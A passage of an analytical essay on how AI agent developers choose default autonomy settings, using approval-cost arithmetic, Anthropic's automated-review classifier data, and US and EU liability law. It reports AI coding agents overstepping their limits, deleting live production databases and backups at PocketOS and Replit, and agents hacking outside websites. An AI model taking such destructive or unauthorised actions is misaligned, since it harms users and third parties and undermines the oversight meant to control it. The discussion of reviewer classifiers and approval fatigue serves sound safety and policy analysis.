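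A user might catch 60% of errors when the agent asks for approval. If 2% of new calendar entries are wrong and each wrong one costs her $2, asking saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $2, or about 2 cents per entry, so the agent should add the entry without asking. If 1% of emails to clients are wrong and each wrong one costs $200, asking saves $1.20 per email, so the agent should ask before sending.

Now suppose the developer makes the agent ask about everything, and Rosa gets so tired of the prompts that she catches only 5% of mistakes. Asking about a client email then saves 0.01 × 0.05 × $200, or 10 cents, and is no longer worth the interruption. The important questions about email have become useless because the agent also asks unnecessary ones about the calendar. This is a good reason not to treat asking as the safe answer whenever the developer is unsure.

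Someone still has to rank actions by their stakes, and the type of action is only a rough guide. "See you at three" and "We accept your offer" could both be emails to a client, but the second may commit the user to a deal. Deleting a calendar entry is easy to undo, but that doesn't help if the entry was for a court hearing and the user notices only after missing it. In the 2025 study of data sharing, participants planning travel chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar decisions but only 17.8% of decisions about cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single setting for travel would have suited few of them. A language model could instead rank each action by its content, but its errors would then become part of the default.

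Stakes alone can't determine when an agent should check in, because the formula also includes q, which rises when the agent is confused. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command. 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous. If Rosa writes "tell Maria we're fine with Friday" and has two Marias in her contacts, the agent should ask which one she means, even if the message is trivial.

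### Where the rules disagree

The table gives one reasonable reading of each rule for two of the agent's actions. For the informed majority, it uses the answers about sharing data, which may not apply to sending messages.

| Rule | Replying to a client | Adding an entry to Rosa's own calendar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed majority | Ask each time | Nearly a tie between asking and acting |
| Penalty default | Draft only, until Rosa has seen the error rate | Suggest only, until Rosa has seen the error rate |
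| Active choice | Whatever Rosa picked at setup | Whatever Rosa picked at setup |
| Least access | No sending until she grants it | No calendar access until she grants it |
| Stakes and reversibility | Ask, unless the message is clearly trivial | Act, and show her the entry |

Nearly all the rules would keep a new agent from writing to clients by itself. They differ more on calendar changes, where a mistake hardly matters. But small actions like these are the most common, so they largely determine how many prompts Rosa sees and whether she is still reading them when one is for an email to her angriest landlord.

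The rules are easier to combine than they look in the table, because each can apply to a different part of the product. Carroll and colleagues expected combining defaults with active choice to be the most useful approach for pensions, and the same is probably true for AI agents. Least access is a good rule for what the agent can reach, and stakes are a good guide to what it may do without asking. Rosa can answer two or three questions at setup about things only she knows. Evidence on what informed users want can settle close calls such as the calendar.

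### People outside the conversation

Four of the five rules, as described so far, could satisfy Rosa completely and still leave her tenants exposed to risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent is about to forward a tenant's reference to the wrong landlord, and Rosa would catch 60% of such mistakes if asked. The mistake would cost her $5 in embarrassment and the tenant $400. Asking saves Rosa an average of 3 cents but costs her 10 cents, so if she were fully informed but selfish, she would switch the question off. Counting the tenant's loss as well, asking saves an average of $2.43.

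The rule based on stakes handles this best, provided that h includes everyone's losses. Sunstein and Thaler use the term "libertarian benevolence" for choosing defaults on behalf of vulnerable third parties, and they see it as a companion to helping the people who make the choice. Such a default would make the agent ask before it forwards anyone's personal documents, even if most users found this annoying.

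But a default that protects outsiders is weak because the person who can change it has the least reason to keep it. Even if Rosa keeps it, she may say yes without thinking when the agent asks. For the worst cases, such as posting tenants' bank details on a public website, a fixed limit makes more sense than a default. But a developer shouldn't use fixed limits for every harm to outsiders. Almost any email carries some risk to its recipient, and an agent that could never take that risk couldn't write one.

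### Bounded, observable and reversible

These rules take the agent's abilities and surroundings as given, but developers can also change the product so that a more autonomous default becomes reasonable. Wu and colleagues asked the programmers in their survey what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy, and coded 175 answers. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, and 59% mentioned at least one of three other things: seeing what the agent does and why (35%), limits on what it can do (34%), and ways to contain or undo its mistakes (19%). One respondent asked for autonomy that was "bounded, observable and reversible", so that it would be hard for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

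Each request corresponds to a variable in the calculation for Rosa's agent. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, which lowers q. Limits on access and ways to undo mistakes both lower h. Showing Rosa what an action will change should raise r, because it gives her something concrete to check. It also helps her notice mistakes afterward, which she has to do before she can undo them.

The email agent could, for example, hold each outgoing message for ten minutes and show a list of the messages waiting to be sent. Deleted messages could stay in a recovery folder for a month. With those two features, a developer could let the agent send routine replies by default with much less risk. The delay wouldn't help if Rosa were asleep, so the agent could hold unusual messages until the morning.

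It is unclear how far the survey applies to someone like Rosa. The respondents were programmers, who can usually recover a file with version control, which may be why so few of them mentioned reversibility. They were also describing what they would want, and people don't always use the safeguards they ask for. Only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. A list of outgoing messages is therefore a poor substitute for caution if Rosa has to open it every day for it to work.

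### The developer's own interest

The director in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example has four options for arranging the food, and none of them is to maximize her own profit. A developer choosing a default autonomy setting does have that option. Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for making automated review the default. It said that the mode was at least as safe as manual approval and that it was associated with more output, citing about 25% more code changes among business customers who had adopted it.

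When safety and sales both favour the same setting, it is harder for outsiders to tell which reason counted for more. On this evidence, a company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about sales would both have chosen automated review, so the choice reveals little about what the company would have done if the tests had gone the other way.

A developer's financial incentive to make an agent more autonomous depends on how customers pay. Customers who pay by the token spend more when an agent runs for longer, but subscribers pay a fixed price, so longer runs mostly add to the developer's costs. Anthropic changed the default for subscribers first and stopped charging them for the reviewing model. In October it also made its browser agent ask before acting in more sessions, which slows the agent down. These decisions suggest that Anthropic doesn't always choose the most autonomous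 setting it can. Still, autonomy can also bring in revenue from subscribers, because those who get more done are more likely to renew.

Competition might punish a developer that chooses a bad default, as it would a cafeteria with terrible food. But Sunstein and Thaler point out that market pressure can leave a cafeteria director a lot of room when customers don't have firm preferences. The pressure on agent developers may be even weaker when it comes to safety. Rosa will notice within a day that one product interrupts her more than another, but she could use both for a year without learning which is more likely to leak a tenant's bank details.

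Evidence from outside the company therefore deserves extra weight. Apollo Research's unseen attacks were a good safeguard against tuning the product to the company's own tests, but Anthropic arranged that work. Anthropic also commissioned the prompt injection tests and designed the scale for grading harm in real sessions. The independent test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately vague requests, produced much worse results.

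There is even less evidence for an agent like Rosa's. When Anthropic announced in October that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps, it noted that the data in its August article were specific to Claude Code. It said it had used the findings to improve the mode across its products, which is reasonable, but a classifier that detects a dangerous shell command may not detect a tactless email to a landlord.

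A developer that wants its claims to be believed could give outside researchers the sessions and let them choose the test cases. It could also make a public commitment before the switch, for instance by announcing how many wrongly sent messages per 10,000 would make it restore the old default. Rosa's developer will have those numbers within weeks of launch, and would find them much harder to explain away if it had already published the limit.

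## What the developer who sets the default is responsible for

Users can lose data even under a default that the developer chose carefully. Under premise 4, whoever knowingly sets a risk that others have not accepted is answerable for it, but people can be responsible for a loss in three ways. They are causally responsible if the loss would not have happened without something they did. They are morally responsible if others can fairly criticise them for the loss, or if they owe the victim an explanation or help. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can make them pay or change the product.

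Causal responsibility for a failure can be spread across several companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management software company. A single call to the cloud provider Railway erased both the database and its backups, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The outage lasted 30 hours and PocketOS's customers lost reservations, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

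The company's founder, Jer Crane, emphasized the systems around the model more than the model's decisions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface deleted the data without asking for confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and broad access tokens let the agent reach one environment from another. Changing any one of these might have prevented the loss or kept it small. DataTalks.Club also lost its live database to a Claude Code agent, but its cloud provider, AWS, restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

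Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS all contributed something to the PocketOS deletion, so knowing the causes doesn't settle who should answer for it.

### Why the developer might be answerable

One reason to hold the developer responsible is that it can change the setting for everyone who keeps the default, while a user can change it only for herself. The developer also trains or selects the model and writes the reviewer's instructions and the prompts. Users also control some of the risk, because they decide whether to leave the password to a live database where an agent can find it.

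The developer is also responsible because it knows more than any one user. A user sees only her own sessions, while the developer can compare thousands. When Anthropic launched automated review in March 2026, it described manual approval as "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By August, it had found that paid testers using manual approval refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A developer with that result can no longer defend manual approval just by pointing out that the agent asks before acting.

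A developer also could not avoid responsibility by declining to test how often its agent's checks fail. Accidents of this kind have been public since at least July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). Since then, any developer of a similar agent has had good reason to run such tests.

Developers can also foresee how users will behave. If a developer expects most people to keep a default, or expects people to change it, it can't treat the results as separate choices that happened to coincide. Anthropic knew by June that at least 62% of command-line users had loosened manual approval, so from then on it could predict what that default would lead to, including the switches to full access.

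Finally, the developer earns money from agents that do more work, and it can spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers. If one subscriber in 100,000 loses $50,000 each year, covering the losses costs 50 cents a year per subscriber, while without coverage the unlucky subscriber bears the whole loss. New York's highest court has reasoned similarly about manufacturers, who know more than buyers about whether a design is safe and can include the cost of accidents in the price.

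Users also benefit from the agent, so the developer's profit alone doesn't justify making the developer pay for all the harm the agent causes. But a developer owes users at least an honest account of the risk if it controls the default setting, knows how often that setting fails and can predict that users will keep it.

### What the objections change

Users of most agents can switch modes, and Anthropic could reasonably point this out to anyone who complained about the August change. Having this option reduces the developer's responsibility towards a user who knew about the setting, but not much towards one who didn't. It doesn't help the people whose bookings or medical records are in the database, because they can't change the setting on someone else's computer.

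Liability could also discourage developers from improving a default. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and allowed six that testers refused. If the commands had been real, six people could have blamed automated review for their losses, while the 800 it protected would probably never have known they were at risk. A developer liable only for losses caused by a change would save money by keeping manual approval.

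The remedy is to judge keeping a default by the same standard as changing it. Under that standard, a developer that kept manual approval when a much better reviewer was ready would be accountable for the 800.

A cautious default can also do more harm than a looser one if users abandon it. Suppose a strict default stops 90% of dangerous actions, but 40% of users find it so irritating that they switch to full access, which stops none. A looser default stops 80%, and only 10% of users leave it for full access. If all users face equally many dangerous actions, the shares that get through are:

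strict default: (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 1) = 46%

looser default: (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 1) = 28%

A developer that knew these figures would know that a strict default would drive many users to turn on full access. If it chose that default anyway, it would be responsible for the choice and could not excuse the result by calling the setting cautious. It would not be responsible for everything users do after they leave the default, because someone who reads a clear warning and turns on full access has made her own decision.

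Premise 4 therefore seems right in its weaker sense, that the developer owes users an explanation of the risk it has set for them. A duty to pay for harm is harder to establish. The case for payment is good when the developer passed over a safer workable default, described its default misleadingly or overrode a decision the user had already made. It is weaker when the developer picked the safest workable setting and published its failure rate, but the user was harmed by bad luck. Society might still want the developer to pay in that case, because it can spread the cost, but the payment would work like insurance and wouldn't imply blame.

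### One deleted database under four settings

Suppose a small company rents out boats and keeps 4,000 customers' bookings in a database. Its programmer, Ines, asks an agent to delete old test data. The agent finds a cloud password in the project's files and uses it to delete a storage volume that turns out to hold the live bookings. Nobody has made a separate backup.

In the first version, Ines had kept the default setting of automated review, and the classifier allowed the command because it misclassified the deletion as part of the cleanup. The developer bears much of the responsibility because it built both the agent that made the mistake and the reviewer that missed it, and it designed the mode so that Ines wouldn't need to check each command. Ines and her employer share some of the blame, because leaving a password in the project and not keeping a backup were ordinary carelessness.

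However, the developer's choice of default may have made little difference. Anthropic's experiment suggests that manual approval would have saved the database only about 5% of the time. Ines can complain that the reviewer performed poorly, but she has a weak case that the developer should have started her in manual approval.

If Ines had lost the database under manual approval, the old default, automated review would probably have prevented the loss, since it blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that testers approved. Its advantage could be smaller in her case, because her instruction was vague and the classifier's early version did badly on vague requests.

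In the second version, Ines had switched to full access months earlier and had understood the dialog asking her to accept responsibility for actions taken without checks. She is therefore mostly responsible for her own losses. The developer is still responsible for a model that deletes things on a guess. The developer would also be partly to blame if full access had been the only easy way to avoid constant prompts, as it nearly was in Claude Code before March 2026.

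Her responsibility depends on how she loosened the setting. If she had clicked Run on one harmless command and a pre-ticked box had changed her mode, as happened to some Cursor users, she would not really have decided to accept more risk, and most of the responsibility would return to the developer.

In the third version, the company's administrator had disabled automated review and full access, so Ines had to approve the agent's commands herself. The prompt to approve the deletion was her 150th that day, and she clicked yes. Approval fatigue made a careful reading unlikely by then, and she could not switch modes, but she is easy to blame because her name is on the approval.

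The employer is mainly responsible here, since it chose the lock and could have read the published evidence about tired reviewers. It might have had good reasons, such as contracts that require a person to approve every change. In that case it should have given Ines fewer prompts or blocked the agent from the live database. The developer has met most of its responsibility if it gave administrators clear figures for each mode. If it sold them manual approval as the safe option, knowing that it wasn't, it is as much to blame as the employer.

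In the last version, Ines had saved manual approval as her setting because she always reads commands that touch the database. An update started her next session in automated review without asking her, and she didn't notice until the bookings were gone. The developer bears most of the responsibility, because it reversed a decision she had made and relied on. It can't defend itself by showing that automated review is safer for the average user, because Ines isn't the average user and might well have refused the command.

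An update can have the same effect without switching the user to a different mode. If Ines had chosen automated review because it blocked a certain kind of deletion, and the developer later changed that mode to allow the deletion, she would have lost that protection even though her setting stayed the same.

The company is answerable to its 4,000 customers in all four versions. Ines's decision to loosen a setting may reduce what the developer owes her, but it is hard to see why it should reduce what the developer owes the customers.

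### American design-defect law

In most US states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. An agent's default is part of its design, so a court could in principle compare it with the other settings the developer might have chosen.

The developer could not necessarily defend itself by pointing to a warning. *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, concerned Roberto Martinez, who was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he mounted it on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air, but Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches. His lawyers argued that a stronger wire loop in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. Competitors already used one, and Goodrich adopted it for similar tyres a year after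 making his.

The court upheld the award of compensation. It followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, whose drafters reasoned that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them. A warning that leaves much of the risk in place is therefore no substitute for a safer design when that design is reasonable. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a dangerous default by advising users in the documentation to check important changes themselves.

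The court also agreed that a manufacturer should not be liable for rejecting an alternative design that would create equal or greater risk in other circumstances. This rule would help a developer that had moved users to automated review. A user who proposed manual approval as the safer design would probably lose, given Anthropic's figures.

She would do better to propose a smaller change, such as a separate confirmation for any command that deletes a live database. Developers can already build such checks. Anthropic now checks whether a project has unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them, and gives the result to its classifier. A similar check could find out whether a backup exists elsewhere before the agent deletes a storage volume.

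New York has a rule that comes even closer to a switchable setting. Elias Fasolas died when a small tree entered the open cab of a loader that he had rented. The manufacturer sold a protective door for about $800 to $1,000, but as an optional extra for this type of loader. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, the judges applied a test from an earlier case, in which a bus company had declined to buy a reversing alarm because of the noise. A manufacturer may leave a safety device optional if three conditions hold:

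1. The buyer knows the product thoroughly and is actually aware that the device is available.
2. There are normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without it.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it for the use the buyer has in mind.

The court ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider these conditions.

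If a court applied the same test to agents, a company that had studied the permission modes and locked one might well meet all three conditions, which would move much of the responsibility from the developer to the company. A user who had never heard of the setting would not meet the first condition. New York courts have also let a design claim go ahead over a tractor that a dealer bought without its standard roll bar and then resold. So the developer may still be responsible if a company turns off a safeguard before giving an agent to someone else, especially if that person doesn't know the safeguard exists.

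The law doesn't require every product to be as safe as possible. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) treats personal autonomy and consumer choice, including access to cheaper but less safe products, as interests that sometimes prevail over safety. On that view, a developer could offer full access as an option for people who understand it, without having to justify making it the default.

US design law is only a partial guide to the deleted bookings. It covers harm to people and property, and many courts won't apply it to purely financial losses. Courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. The boat company would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may well limit what it can recover. The cases about tyres and loaders are closely analogous to autonomy settings, but for now they don't establish a rule for them.

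### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new liability rules apply more directly to the setting. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have their national laws in force by 9 December. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, so the new rules don't automatically cover everything an agent did after the August switch.

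Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its design and foreseeable use. According to its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A programmer who approves a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones seems to fit that example well.

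Several of the directive's rules affect how responsibility differs across the four versions of Ines's story. A court may reduce or cancel compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which could affect a user who had knowingly turned on full access. But a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person because a third party also contributed to the damage, or exclude that liability by contract.

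A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if a software update under its control caused the defect. An update can count as a new product if it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk or changes the kind of hazard. Moving users to a riskier default might qualify, but a change that made the agent safer in every respect probably wouldn't.

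The developer gets some protection too. A product isn't defective merely because the company later releases a better one, so Anthropic's adoption of automated review doesn't by itself prove that manual approval was defective. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That would be difficult for a weakness the developer had measured in its own tests. Avoiding the tests wouldn't help either, because the standard is what was discoverable, and not what the company happened to know. (Member states may keep or introduce some exceptions to this defence.)

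The directive would still do almost nothing about the 4,000 lost bookings, because only natural persons can claim and the boat company isn't one. It also excludes the destruction of data used for professional purposes, even if the data is used privately as well. A family whose agent deleted the only copies of its holiday photographs could claim for material losses, including the cost of recovering them, but a wedding photographer who lost a client's pictures in the same way could not. The directive doesn't cover leaks either, although other laws do.

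### Four rules about safe settings

Other European and British laws deal with defaults or human oversight more explicitly, but each of them covers a narrower part of the problem.

Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection by default since 25 May 2018. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must, by default, process only the data necessary for each purpose. Its defaults must also not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The rule therefore covers some of what an agent's autonomy setting controls. A company may break it by deploying an agent that, by default, reads every customer's record to answer a question about one of them, or can post those records on a public website.

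This duty falls mainly on the organisation using the data, which in the example is the boat company. The developer has it only for data processing where it decides the purposes and means. Article 25(2) also doesn't determine whether an agent should ask before deleting something. The GDPR covers accidental deletion through its security rules, under which the boat company might have to report the loss of the bookings to a regulator within 72 hours.

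The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, comes closer to regulating the developer's preset. Manufacturers will have to supply products with digital elements, including downloadable software, in a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

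This rule probably covers a coding agent's default setting if it affects security, for instance by letting a hostile web page trick the agent into sending out passwords. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong database, with no attacker involved. The rule also depends on the manufacturer's assessment of cybersecurity risks, so it doesn't prescribe a particular permission mode.

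Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A provider whose only safeguard was a person approving hundreds of prompts a day would have trouble showing that this oversight was effective.

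An ordinary programming agent isn't a high-risk system, so the article doesn't apply to Ines's settings, though it resembles a rule about them. It would apply to the autonomy setting of an agent that screened job applicants or assessed people's credit, because the Act classes those uses as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the main list of high-risk uses.

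Since 29 April 2024, Britain has banned manufacturers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers, from shipping them all with the same easily guessed password. Each product must have its own password, or the user must set one. The rule doesn't cover an agent that someone downloads to a laptop, but it is a good model for a law that would, because it prohibits a dangerous default and lets manufacturers choose among the acceptable ones.

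An equivalent rule for agents might forbid developers from making full access the default for new users, except on an isolated machine. None of the four programming agents compared earlier has such a default, so the rule would mostly affect less careful competitors.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

US regulators can also influence a product's design through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Several companies had recently disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas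 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The FTC's demands cover documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to changes in the design of its models. The article doesn't mention permission modes, and an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

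The FTC's general powers could still apply to a default. A company deceives consumers if it makes misleading claims that matter to their decisions, so a developer that advertised a permission mode as safer than manual approval would need evidence for that claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A developer could argue that users can avoid the harm by switching modes, but that argument would be much weaker if few users knew about the other modes or if switching left them worse off.

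### What the developer owes

None of these laws would specify exactly which mode Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor should start people in. But the reasons for holding developers accountable support some more practical duties, which a developer could meet with any default.

A developer should publish its evidence for the default. Users and employers need to know how many dangerous actions each mode stops, how many harmless ones it blocks, and which kinds of action it never checks. The developer should measure every mode on the same actions so that people can compare the figures. Anthropic has published more than its rivals about how its users behave, including a direct comparison with human reviewers, but it should also publish how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

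The developer should also measure how many users keep the default and which settings the others switch to. A useful report would give the share of users and the share of actions under each effective level of permission, and separate people who chose a setting from people whose employer chose it. If many users were switching to full access, the developer would know that its cautious default was causing some of the risk it was meant to prevent.

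Developers should tell users about a change before it affects them, inside the product and in plain language, even when a mode keeps its name and only what it does changes. A blog post a week ahead helps administrators and enthusiasts but doesn't reach most other users. A message such as "The agent may now send code to your main branch without asking" would be more useful to most programmers than a new paragraph deep in the documentation.

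An update should preserve the settings users have already chosen. Anthropic mostly did this in August by leaving saved defaults alone, but its September rules for project files could still switch a user who had saved manual approval to automated review. Cursor's ticked box was worse, because it replaced a deliberate choice when the user was trying to do something else. A developer may sometimes have to tighten a setting immediately to close a serious security hole, and can reasonably explain afterwards. It has no comparable excuse for loosening a setting without asking, because if it waited a few days, the user would only see some extra prompts.

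After the change, the developer should count the commands its reviewer refuses and also look for harm the reviewer failed to prevent, such as deleted databases and misdirected emails. Users need an easy way to report such harm, and so do people who don't use the agent but whose data it has damaged.

Small trials can't rule out rare but serious losses. If a developer sees none in *n* independent sessions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% interval. After 30,000 sessions without a serious loss, the rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or up to 100 serious losses a day for a product with a million daily sessions. A developer with that many users should therefore roll out a new default in stages, keep counting losses after each stage, and be ready to restore the old setting if the losses are worse than expected.
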